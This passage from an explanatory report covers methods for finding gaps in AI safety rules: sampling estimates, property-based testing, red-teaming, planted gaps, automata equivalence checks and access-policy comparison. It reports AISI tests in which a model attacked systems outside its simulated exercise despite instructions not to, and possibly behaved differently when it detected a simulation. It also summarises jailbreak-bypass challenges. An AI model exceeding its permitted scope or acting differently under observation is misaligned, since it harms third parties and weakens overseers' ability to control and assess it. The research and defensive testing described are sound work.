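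Even in the best of these results, a human reviewer would have to answer 19,905 questions, which would take about seven eight-hour days at ten seconds each. Attribute exploration learned the same animal data exactly with 101 questions. It does much worse on some other data, and on one artificial example it needed 46,674 questions where sampling needed about 1,900. Its questions are also harder to answer because they are about general claims, and Baader and Sertkaya's biologists sometimes confirmed claims that were false.

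### Estimating the kinds of violation nobody has seen

The sampled equivalence test stops at the first disagreement. A developer who keeps sampling can use the violations found to estimate how likely the next behaviour is to show a new kind of violation. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is the number of kinds of violation seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 behaviours of an office agent and find 40 violations. The agent sent credentials to an outsider in 22 of them, deleted files without confirmation in 11, and shared a private calendar in four. The other three are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 3/1,000, so about three in every thousand further behaviours should show a kind of violation that the reviewers haven't seen. Even if the developer writes rules that fully cover all six kinds, about 0.3% of behaviours will probably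 still be violations that the rules don't cover.

If we remove one of the 1,000 behaviours at random, its kind of violation will be missing from the other 999 only if that behaviour was one of the three single sightings, which has a probability of 3/1,000. A new draw is in nearly the same position as the removed behaviour, so it should be of a new kind about as often.

Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. He focused on *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many inputs to see whether any makes the software fail. Each input is like a sighting of an animal, and each part of the code it reaches is like a species. A tester who has run a fuzzer for a week without a crash can estimate how likely the next input is to reach new code. If every undiscovered bug lies in code that no input has reached, the next input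 can't be more likely to reveal a bug than to reach new code.

For safety rules, the estimate depends on how reviewers sort violations into kinds. If they treated all 40 violations above as different, it would be 4% instead of 0.3%. A sample in which no kind appears exactly once doesn't prove that reviewers have seen every kind, because a kind that occurs once in 1,000 behaviours has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful an unseen violation would be, and it leaves out kinds that reviewers see but don't recognise.

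### Random tests of formal specifications

Human judgement makes sampling slow, but for some formal specifications a computer can do the judging. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a program, a formal specification of what it should do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is useless if the specification permits wrong results, so the researchers check specifications with *property-based testing*, in which a computer generates random cases and looks for one that breaks a stated property.

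Yueyang Feng (2026) gives sorting as an example in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post about the same method. A language model might specify that the result must be in ascending order and contain every element of the original list. For the list 3, 1, 2, this specification permits the correct answer 1, 2, 3, but it also permits 1, 2, 3, 10, which would be called a gap in a set of safety rules.

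The method starts from test cases, each with an input and its correct output, and makes three checks:

- that the specification covers the input;
- that it accepts the correct output;
- that it rejects every other output.

The third check is a completeness query about a single input. The computer generates other outputs and checks whether the specification accepts any of them. No person has to judge these outputs, because the test case already establishes that the input has only one right answer.

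Feng and colleagues applied the checks to VERINA and CLEVER, two published collections of programming tasks with reference specifications. According to Feng's post, the tests flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of the 104 in CLEVER that converted cleanly to a testable form, or about 10% overall. Further checks with an AI theorem prover brought VERINA's total to 16. The paper classifies 28 of the 34 problems as specifications that permit too much. CLEVER's maintainers acknowledged all 18 problems in their collection. VERINA's maintainers acknowledged 15 and were still reviewing the remaining one.

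These were reference specifications that their authors had already vetted, which is further evidence that people approve specifications with gaps. Random testing was also faster. It found its 13 problems in VERINA in nine minutes, while the theorem prover took about eight hours. But it missed three of the 16 known problems, and there may be others that neither method found.

Testing did less well on specifications that language models had written for the VERINA tasks. Seven of the 188 had errors that another language model had missed, and the random tests caught two. The other five were all too strict, which testing catches only if a test case happens to include a correct output that the specification rejects.

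Completely random outputs rarely expose a gap. One CLEVER task is to write a number in binary with "db" at each end, so that 0 becomes "db0db". The reference specification also accepts "db/db", because of a quirk in how it converts characters to digits. A generator that produced random strings of five lower-case letters would get the four fixed letters right once in 456,976 attempts on average. The researchers therefore also make small changes to the correct output, such as replacing one character or adding an element to a list. The reason, according to Feng's post, is that bad outputs tend to look much like good ones.

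The same trick helps with the office agent. We start with r, s, which everyone agrees is unacceptable, and insert one random action at a random position. One of the 12 possible insertions produces the gap r, o, s, compared with one in 64 for uniform draws. Fifty random insertions miss the gap about 1% of the time, compared with 46% for fifty uniform draws.

Applying this method to safety rules has two drawbacks. First, a person still has to judge each altered behaviour, because most requests to an agent have many acceptable responses and a developer can't treat everything except one known response as a violation. Feng acknowledges this limit even for programs, since some tasks have several correct outputs, and suggests letting users define which outputs count as equivalent. Second, the altered behaviours no longer follow the distribution of ordinary use, so if fifty of them reveal nothing,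 Angluin's formula doesn't show how often the deployed agent will break the rules. The developer gives up a statistical guarantee for a better chance of finding a gap, as red-teamers do when they deliberately search for failures.

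## Replacing the question with red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, by people or by programs. A red team can answer a completeness query by naming a behaviour that the rules permit but shouldn't, which a learner can use as a counterexample. But a red team can never answer "yes", because if it finds nothing, the rules may be complete or the team may have run out of time or ideas.

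L* stops only when the oracle accepts a rule set. A developer who uses a red team as the oracle therefore has to decide how much searching is enough, and then treat the rule set as accepted. How far to trust the final rule set depends on how well the team searched and what it was looking for.

### Broken rules and missing rules

Suppose the office agent runs under the faulty rule, which forbids sending only when it comes immediately after reading. One red-teamer gets the agent to read a confidential file and send it straight away. Another gets it to check a calendar between reading the file and sending it. Both have made the agent leak a file, but only the second has found a gap in the rules. The first has found an *enforcement failure*, because the agent did something its rules already forbid.

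| What the agent did | Do the rules forbid it? | Is it unacceptable? | What the red team has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, s | Yes | Yes | An enforcement failure |
| r, o, s | No | Yes | A gap |
| r, a, s | No | No | Nothing |

The developer has to make the agent obey the rule in the first case and change the rule in the second. Only the second result answers whether the rules are complete.

Most AI red-teaming looks for enforcement failures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. A harmful answer that the policies permit would not count as a success by that standard.

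One of AISI's later tests shows how the two kinds of failure can overlap. AISI gave OpenAI's models a simulated cybersecurity exercise and watched for attacks on software outside the exercise (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

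Before the rewrite, someone could have blamed the attacks on instructions that left the limit unclear. Afterwards, each attack broke an explicit rule, so each was an enforcement failure. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

### Paying people to find what a classifier misses

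In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find errors in two classifiers that flagged web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. A hateful page that the first classifier failed to flag, for example, was a gap. The researchers particularly wanted errors that a classifier made confidently, because the usual checks concentrate on cases where it is unsure.

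Random sampling is a slow way to find hateful pages that a classifier has passed. Hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If the classifier is correct on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed. About 1,000 of those pages will be harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers online to submit pages they thought the classifier would get wrong, and had separate, trusted judges decide whether the classifier was wrong. The first version of the task worked badly because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. Some also submitted random pages and insisted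 that the classifier was wrong.

In the final version, the researchers made the two kinds of error separate tasks. They also paid people up to 50 cents for finding a mistake, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident. For comparison, they had people check a random sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores, which usually turns up more errors than a plain random sample.

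For hate speech, the classifier was wrong about 27% of the pages that workers submitted and 9% of those in a random sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with complete confidence. Most errors in the random sample were near misses. The errors that workers found also seemed to form coherent groups, so they probably exposed whole kinds of page that the classifier missed.

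These percentages are measured per page, so they do not show which method finds more errors per hour. Finding a suitable page takes longer than judging one that somebody else supplies. Attenberg and colleagues also assumed that nobody would dispute the correct label for a page, which is often untrue of safety rules.

### Designing a search for gaps

A developer who wants to find gaps in the rules has to give participants different instructions from those in an ordinary red-team exercise. The developer should show them the written rules, ask them to find something unacceptable that the rules permit, and tell them that they earn nothing for getting the system to break a rule. Participants don't necessarily need access to the system, because a written description can expose a gap, but a demonstration proves that the system can do what they describe.

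*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses a similar task. Its software approximates a classifier's confident decisions with a set of readable rules. Workers then see one rule and look for a case that fits it but that the classifier gets wrong. Showing workers a rule focuses their search but may also narrow it, as the sample objectives did in Bond and colleagues' study. Some participants should therefore make their own lists before they read the rules.

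Someone then has to judge whether the rules permit each submitted behaviour and whether it is unacceptable. Different people should answer these two questions, because a judge who has just found that the rules permit something may be inclined to accept it. Participants should answer neither, since they have money at stake. The wording is unclear if the judges can't agree on what the rules permit, but if they can't agree on whether the behaviour is acceptable, that question is unsettled and the developer has to decide it.

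*Beat the Machine* suggests that participants will look for the easiest way to earn the bonus. If the developer pays for every behaviour that exposes a gap, someone can submit r, o, s, then r, o, o, s, and so on, although one correction to the rule closes all of these gaps. It would be better to pay once for each correction the rules need, and more if the harm is serious. If the same fund also paid for overreach, participants would probably submit many harmless behaviours that the rules forbid and few gaps.

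### Two tests of one safeguard

Anthropic's tests of a safeguard for its Claude models show how much can remain uncertain when people look for a way past a safeguard and don't find one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules listing permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on these examples to screen requests and replies. They then invited people to try to get past a prototype. Participants aimed for a *universal* bypass, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

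Nobody found one. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons and described the outcome in a post also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Prototype | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours of effort | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
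| Universal bypass found | No | Yes, by one participant |

The revised version held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them using a method that Anthropic judged universal. If the test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have had a second null result.

The larger number of participants may have helped, but the tests differed in other ways. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy, whereas Anthropic found that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points with its updated system. Participants in the public test could also track their progress with an automatic grader, while those in the first test mostly got one round of feedback and one retry.

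The first result was also weaker evidence than 4,720 hours might suggest. If people had found universal bypasses of the prototype at the rate seen in the public test, one in 3,700 hours, there would still have been a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of testing a successor, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the same rate, the chance of finding no universal bypass in 1,700 hours is 63%. These calculations treat every hour as equally productive, which is doubtful because all four successes in the public test came in the last two days.

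The result also depends on what counts as success. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a universal bypass, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a concerning weakness. In nine of the 113 reports on the prototype, for example, participants partly succeeded, getting at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues add that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so the scores overstate how useful some of their answers were.

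In both tests, participants tried to get answers that the written rules already forbade. Their roughly 8,400 hours of work therefore tested how well the rules were enforced, and gave almost no evidence about whether the rules left out some kind of dangerous content.

### What a null result can tell a developer

A red team's report that it "found nothing" means little without a record of how hard the team tried. AISI has found a universal bypass in every system it has tested, but the effort needed has varied widely. Its experts needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The most recent figure, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026).

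The effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards also varies by topic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of AISI said that bypassing one model's took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A two-hour search limited to biology could therefore have found nothing and missed how weak the safeguards were elsewhere.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, expresses effort in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it says it found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but got past two other models for under $300 each. Readers can compare $14,000 with what an attacker might be willing to spend, which they couldn't do if FAR.AI had reported only that two models passed.

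The choice of red-teamer can matter more than the time spent searching. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI describes a simulated company network whose security design experts had reviewed and in which nobody had planted a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If AISI had tested only the older model, it would have found no sign of a way in.

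This was a test of network security, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. AISI had also accidentally misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier start than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That mistake is an example of a flaw that careful builders overlooked.

A developer could report who searched a safety rule set for gaps, for how long, on which topics, with what tools and for what reward. Suppose 40 people, including lawyers, customer-support staff and a group using AI agents, spend a total of 600 hours on the office agent's rules and find no gap. If people like these find gaps at a steady rate, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 200 hours. A group with different experience might still find a gap in an afternoon.

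### Planted gaps

A developer can learn more from red-teaming by planting gaps in the rules. Someone outside the red team makes a copy of the rules and deletes or weakens 20 of them, each in a way that permits something clearly unacceptable. The red team searches the copy without knowing which gaps were planted, and earns the same reward for finding a planted gap as for finding a real one. If it finds 12 of the 20 planted gaps, and those gaps resemble real ones, its estimated chance of finding any given gap is d = 12/20 = 0.6. This estimate is rough because only 20 gaps were planted, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

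This makes a null result more informative. If a rule set has one real gap, the team has a 40% chance of missing it. If it has three, and the team has the same independent chance of finding each, it would miss all three only 6% of the time. A null result is therefore good evidence against many gaps but weak evidence against a single one. In the earlier example, where 20% of proposed rule sets are complete, a null result with d = 0.6 raises the probability of completeness to only 38%.

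The estimate also helps when the team finds real gaps. If the team finds three alongside the 12 planted ones, the rules probably had about 3/0.6 = 5 real gaps to begin with, so about two remain.

The method's weak point is its assumption that planted gaps resemble real ones. Real gaps survive review because nobody thought of them, but people can plant only gaps they can think of. Suppose the rules have 20 real gaps. Ten are like the planted ones, and the team finds each with probability 0.6. The other ten are of unfamiliar kinds, and the team finds each with probability 0.1. On average, the team finds seven real gaps. Dividing seven by 0.6, the detection rate for planted gaps, gives an estimated total of about 12. The estimate therefore implies that about five gaps remain, when the actual number is 13.

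Developers can reduce this error by planting gaps that were once real. They could restore an old version of a rule whose gap was discovered only after an incident, since reviewers had already missed that gap at least once. AISI did something similar when it based its simulated exercises on earlier incidents. But it warned that a full assessment also requires "spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models", and called this an open technical question. Participants may also have heard of the old gaps.

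A biased estimate can still be a useful warning. If a team finds only five of 20 planted gaps, and real ones are probably harder to find, the developer has good reason to doubt the team when it reports finding no gaps. Planted gaps can also show which of two teams searches better, at least for the kinds of gap planted.

The main case for red-teaming is that any gap the team finds is real, and the developer can close it before anyone exploits it. This is true whether the team would have found 90% of the other gaps or 10%, so the case doesn't depend on estimating d. Red-teamers can also find behaviours too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size, which matters most when attackers are searching for them too.

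## Checking equivalence by machine up to a bound

Red teams and random samples leave most behaviours unexamined. A computer can examine more of them if the target and the rule set are both formal, meaning that a program can compute the verdict each gives on any behaviour. A *bounded equivalence check* compares two formal rule sets, or a rule set and a working system, on every behaviour up to a stated size. For some kinds of rule, agreement up to a known size proves agreement at every size, so a check up to that size answers the equivalence query exactly.

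### Running two automata side by side

In the office example, the target and the faulty rule are both automata with three states. A computer can compare them by giving both the same actions and recording which pairs of states they reach. These pairs are the states of a combined machine called the *product* of the two automata. There are at most 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and the rule is wrong if the automata can reach a pair in which only one of them is in its breached state.

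The computer searches breadth-first, so it tries every sequence of one action before any sequence of two. It never needs to explore the same pair twice.

| Shortest sequence | Target's state | Rule's state | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Clean | Clean | Yes |
| r | Holding | Just read | Yes |
| r, s | Breached | Breached | Yes |
| r, o | Holding | Clean | Yes |
| r, o, s | Breached | Clean | No |

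A check that stopped at length 2 would find no difference, although the rule has a gap that appears at length 3, with r, o, s.

If the search continues, it reaches six pairs in all. Whenever the rule is breached in one of these pairs, the target is breached too, which proves that the rule has no overreach at any length. The same search therefore answers the completeness query and the subset query separately.

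### How long the sequences need to be

The shortest route to a pair never passes through the same pair twice. So if two automata with n₁ and n₂ states differ, some counterexample has at most n₁n₂ − 1 actions, which is 8 in the office example. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the best possible bound is much lower, n₁ + n₂ − 2. This is 4 for the office agent, so comparing the 341 sequences of up to four actions, including the empty one, shows whether the automata agree on sequences of every length.

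Bordais and Neider (2025) prove the bound in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* by sorting states into groups. The method starts with a single list of the states of both automata, six in this case. It separates the breached states from the rest, then splits any group whose members can give different verdicts after one more action, then after two more, and so on.

| Further actions allowed | Groups of states not yet told apart |
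|---|---|
| 0 | Both breached; all the others |
| 1 | Both breached; holding and just read; both clean |
| 2 | Both breached; holding; just read; both clean |
| 3 | Both breached; holding; just read; target's clean; rule's clean |

If one round splits nothing, no later round will either, because each round depends only on the groups from the round before. Every earlier round adds at least one group. The sorting starts with two groups and cannot end with more than n₁ + n₂, so at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 rounds can split a group. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that, the automata agree on every sequence. Here the starting states are the two clean ones, and they separate in round three because of r, o, s.

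Bordais and Neider also show that some pairs of automata differ only on sequences at least as long as the bound. Suppose an agent has only one possible action. One three-state automaton forbids doing it exactly once, and another forbids doing it 1, 4, 7 times and so on. The two first differ when the agent acts four times.

Searching through pairs of states remains feasible long after there are too many sequences to list. The earlier rule that forbids sending after reading only when fewer than fifty actions come between needs an automaton with 52 states: one clean, one breached, and fifty to count the actions since the last read. The length bound is then 53, which allows about 10³² sequences. The product has at most 156 pairs, so a computer finds the gap almost instantly, whereas uniform random sampling would almost never find it.

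These bounds assume that each action leads from a state to exactly one next state. For nondeterministic automata, in which an action can lead to several states, Demaine and colleagues report a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states.

A rule in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead the user", has no such bound because it has no states to count. A developer can translate the rule into an automaton and compare it with another automaton, but the comparison doesn't show that either one matches the rule. Some safeguards are neural networks that classify text, and these also have no small set of states to count. If a check of such a safeguard finds no error in messages of up to ten words, it supports a claim only about messages that short.

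### When the target can only be tested

Often the developer has an automaton for the rule set but not for the target, and can only try behaviours and observe the verdicts. No finite set of tests is enough by itself to show that the two are equivalent, because a faulty rule like the one with the fifty-action limit can agree with the target on every test. The developer therefore has to assume something about the target, usually a limit on its number of states.

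The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) devised independently, turns this assumption into a list of tests. Suppose the proposed automaton has n states and the smallest automaton for the target has at most m more. In the version that Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe, each test joins three parts:

1. a sequence that takes the proposed automaton to one of its states;
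2. any sequence of up to m + 1 actions;
3. a sequence from a set W, chosen so that some member of W tells any two of the automaton's states apart.

For the faulty office rule, the empty sequence leads to the *clean* state, r leads to *just read*, and r, s leads to *breached*. The set W needs only two members: the empty sequence, which distinguishes *breached* from the other states, and s, which distinguishes *just read* from *clean*. Even with m = 0, one of the tests is the sequence r, o, s. The first action reaches *just read*, the second follows the misplaced arrow, and the third checks where that arrow led.

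*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives the proof in two steps. If the target passes the tests, the sequences in the first part must lead it to n different states. It has at most m other states, so m further actions are enough to reach them all. One more action then tries every arrow out of every state, and the sequences in W check that each arrow leads to the right state.

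If the target passes every test and the assumption about its size is true, the rule set is exactly right. Unlike the guarantee from random sampling, this one involves no probability and doesn't depend on how often each behaviour occurs.

With k possible actions, the number of tests is roughly n·k^(m+1)·|W|, where |W| is the number of sequences in W. For the office agent (n = 3, k = 4, |W| = 2), this gives 96 tests at m = 1 and 1,536 at m = 3. The formula counts only tests whose middle part has the full m + 1 actions. The next table also includes tests with shorter middle parts, and it slightly overstates the number of distinct tests because some combinations produce the same sequence.

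| Extra states allowed (m) | Tests, at most | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 126 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 2,046 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 32,766 | 91 hours |
| 10 | 33,554,430 | About 47 working years |

If m is too small, the rule set can pass every test and still have a gap. Suppose the developer proposes the three-state automaton that was correct in the original example, but the reviewers also have an unstated objection to an agent sending six messages in a row. The smallest automaton for this new target has eight states because it must count the messages. At m = 3, the proposal and the target agree on all 2,046 tests, since no test contains six sends in a row before a breach. The assumption holds only if m is at least 5.

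### When a person supplies the verdicts

If the target is a person's judgement, the W-method replaces the question "Is this rule set exactly right?" with many membership queries, each about a single behaviour. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, describes this substitution as normal practice in automata learning, where the target is usually software. A program can process thousands of tests overnight and returns the same result when a test is repeated.

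People are less suitable. If a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each behaviour, the chance of getting all 126 right is only 28%. The result can also depend on a single answer. At m = 0, the 30 combinations for the faulty office rule produce 23 different sequences, and only r, o, s exposes the gap. If the reviewer calls that sequence acceptable, the faulty rule passes. Many of the other sequences are strange, such as sending twice and then stopping, and people may judge them carelessly.

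The method fits better when a developer has approved a formal rule set and wants to know whether a monitoring program enforces it. The program then supplies the verdicts. This checks whether the program matches the rules, but not whether the rules are complete.

### Smaller suites and weaker assumptions

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) argues that developers rarely have reason to expect only a few extra states, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. For example, if the office agent has to remember whether the user has confirmed a request, its target could have twice as many states.

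They propose to limit distance instead, by assuming that every state of the target lies within m actions of a state reached by the first part of some test. They prove that the W-method's existing tests work under this assumption, which allows far more states. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 possible inputs, tests built for two extra states also cover targets with up to 9,309 states. For the office agent at m = 3, the same formula gives 213 states instead of six. The target that forbids six sends in a row is still outside this class, because its last counting state is five actions from the start.

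Several newer methods use fewer tests but lose some of this wider coverage. Vaandrager and Melse describe a suite of five tests for a turnstile with two states. The suite catches every faulty version with up to three states but misses one with five, even though that version's extra states are all one action away.

According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), most improvements on the W-method change the last part of the tests, the sequences used to tell states apart. Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by restricting the middle part. One of their versions mostly leaves out inputs that, in the proposed automaton, never change the state or only lead to a dead end. In a toy coffee machine with four inputs, leaving out two cuts the suite from 112 tests to 12.

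A developer cannot check in advance whether such a restriction is safe. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix several test suites and draw more often from those that have already found counterexamples. They tested this method on 23 models of components in ASML's chip-making machines, using a fixed number of test steps. It learned 12 of the models correctly in at least 80% of runs, compared with three for the standard method. Saving test steps this way is riskier for safety rules, because a gap may depend on repeating an action that the proposed rules treat as irrelevant.

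*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* uses the fact that errors are permanent in some systems, so continuing a test after an error reveals nothing new. Breaches are permanent in the office agent's target, so each test can end at the first breach. This reduces the number of different sequences at m = 0 from 23 to 15, without weakening the guarantee for targets in which breaches are permanent.

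The same paper goes further by using a reference model that lists which sequences avoid errors. In a toy version of a protocol for secure internet connections, this cuts a suite of seven tests to one. But the guarantee holds only if every sequence the reference marks as an error really is one. Otherwise, the shortened suite may leave out the test that would have revealed the mistake.

### Comparing versions of an access policy

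Access-control policies state who may do what with which data. A policy usually permits or denies each request separately, based on attributes such as the person's role, the file and the action, so there are no long sequences of requests to search. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,048,576 possible requests. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can often compare two policies without trying every request. It searches for a request that one policy permits and the other denies. If it proves that none exists, the policies are equivalent.

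Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented an early tool for this, Margrave, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. Given a property that the policy must have, such as "no student can assign grades", Margrave looks for a request that violates it. Developers often haven't stated any such properties. In that case, Margrave can still compare two versions of the policy and produce requests that they treat differently. This comparison is called *change-impact analysis*.

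*The impact of adding TAs*, a Brown University tutorial for the tool, describes someone who introduces a mistake while extending a working policy for faculty and students to cover teaching assistants. It reports that carefully reading the differences between the old and new policies reveals most of the errors that a check against formal properties would find. This helps developers who can't write down everything the policy should guarantee, because they only have to notice that a particular change is wrong.

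When safety rules change, a behaviour that was forbidden and is now permitted may be a new gap, while one that was permitted and is now forbidden may be a new overreach. A developer who has just rewritten a rule to make it clearer could ask for only the newly permitted behaviours, and would expect to find none.

Amazon Web Services uses a tool called Zelkova to check its customers' access policies in a similar way. Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and has a solver compare what they permit. Amazon uses it, for example, to detect whether a policy makes stored files public. The customer's policy may be long, but the policy it is compared with is short enough for most people to understand.

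### Who vouches for the reference

All these checks compare a rule set with a *reference*, such as an automaton, an earlier version or a stated property. The reference stands in for the target, so a "no difference" result is only as reliable as the reference. If the old and new versions of the office rule both forbid sending only when it immediately follows reading, change-impact analysis reports no difference, and the gap remains. The Margrave tutorial recommends the method for extensions to code that is already stable, so someone must have reason to trust the earlier version.

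References can be wrong even after experts have checked them, as the faulty reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER show. Approving a formal reference means answering a completeness query, and people in the capture-the-flag studies answered such queries poorly.

Developers can make the reference easier to approve by keeping it small. The property "Credentials never leave the organisation without confirmation" covers only part of the target, but a reviewer can examine it more thoroughly than a forty-page policy. If the developer formalises it correctly, a machine can prove that the whole rule set forbids every violation of it. The proof shows that the rules are complete for that harm, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody has expressed as a property.

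Two teams can also formalise the same written policy separately and compare the results by machine. Each difference shows that one team made a mistake or that the policy is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have overlooked the same case. Someone still has to decide what the policy should be in each case where the two versions differ.

The reference and the rule set also share a list of actions, so the comparison covers only what that list can express. Frohme warns that a model may miss critical behaviour if it can't represent some feature of a system. Suppose the office agent pastes a confidential file into a calendar invitation, and the log records this as "anything else", which both automata treat as o. The product search can prove that the automata agree on every sequence of r, a, s and o even though the file has left the organisation.

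## Asking people about single cases and differences

A machine can find the cases on which two formal rule sets differ, but a person still has to say which rule set is right about them. People may answer that question better than one about a whole rule set, because they have a specific behaviour to judge. A learning algorithm can therefore keep several candidate rule sets and look for a *distinguishing case*, a behaviour that they classify differently. It then asks a person about that case and discards the candidates that don't match the answer.

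### Choosing between candidates

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used this method to write small programs automatically in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010). Samanta's university lecture *Constraint-based Search, Part II* sets out the steps. A solver looks for a program that is built from a fixed list of components and fits all the examples so far. It then looks for a second program that also fits them but behaves differently on some input. If it finds one, the learner asks for the correct output on that input, adds the answer to the examples and starts again. Otherwise, the learner passes the first program on for a final check.

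One of the lecture's examples is a program that picks out the lowest 0 in a binary number, so that 0010 0101 becomes 0000 0010. A program that always returns 0000 0010 would also give the right answer for that input. The input 0010 0000 distinguishes them, because the right answer is 0000 0001.

Suppose the learner has three candidate rules for the office agent, each of which forbids sending for a different length of time after the agent reads a confidential file.

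| The candidate forbids sending | r, o, s | r, a, s |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after reading | Permitted | Permitted |
| After reading, until the agent has anonymised | Forbidden | Permitted |
| For ever after reading | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The candidates differ on only two of the 64 sequences of three actions (r, o, s and r, a, s), so the reviewer doesn't need to see the other 62. If the reviewer calls r, o, s acceptable, only the first candidate is left. If the reviewer calls it unacceptable, their answer on r, a, s decides between the other two. A reviewer who has the original target in mind rejects r, o, s and accepts r, a, s, which leaves the correct rule.

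With more candidates, the learner should choose cases that divide them as evenly as possible. If each case halves the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough for a thousand candidates. At worst, as in Angluin's example with a single unacceptable behaviour, each question removes only one candidate and the learner needs 999 questions.

### When the right rule is not on the list

In a distinguishing case, some candidate rules permit the behaviour and others forbid it, so either answer leaves at least one candidate. If all the candidates are wrong, the learner can ask distinguishing questions until one remains, get a truthful answer every time, and still finish with a wrong rule.

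Suppose the reviewers also object to the agent sending six messages in a row. All three candidates permit this, so a question chosen to tell them apart need not include it. After the same two answers as before, the learner returns the second candidate, which has a gap because it permits the six messages.

The result can also depend on which distinguishing case the learner picks. Suppose the reviewers think that anonymising a file covers only the next message, so r, a, s is acceptable but r, a, s, s is not. Either sequence separates the last two candidates, but a true answer about either one leaves the learner with a wrong rule. If the learner asks about r, a, s, it keeps the second candidate, which has a gap. If it asks about r, a, s, s, it keeps the third, which has no gap but wrongly forbids r, a, s.

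*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) therefore includes a correctness query in its account of the 2010 method. The learner uses this query to ask whether the whole program is right, and makes it only when a single program still fits the examples. Distinguishing cases thus reduce the number of whole-rule questions, but the learner still has to ask one at the end.

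Program synthesis can reveal that every candidate program is wrong, because the correct output for an input may match none of them. A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" can't reveal this about candidate rules that disagree, because either verdict matches at least one of them. A developer can partly make up for this by also asking about behaviours on which all the candidate rules agree. If a reviewer disagrees with them all, the right rule is missing.

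### Programmers who judged tests

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried a form of this method on programmers in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Their tool, TiCoder, builds on an earlier version described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from a request in plain English. The tool shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly, then discards the candidates that contradict the user's answer.

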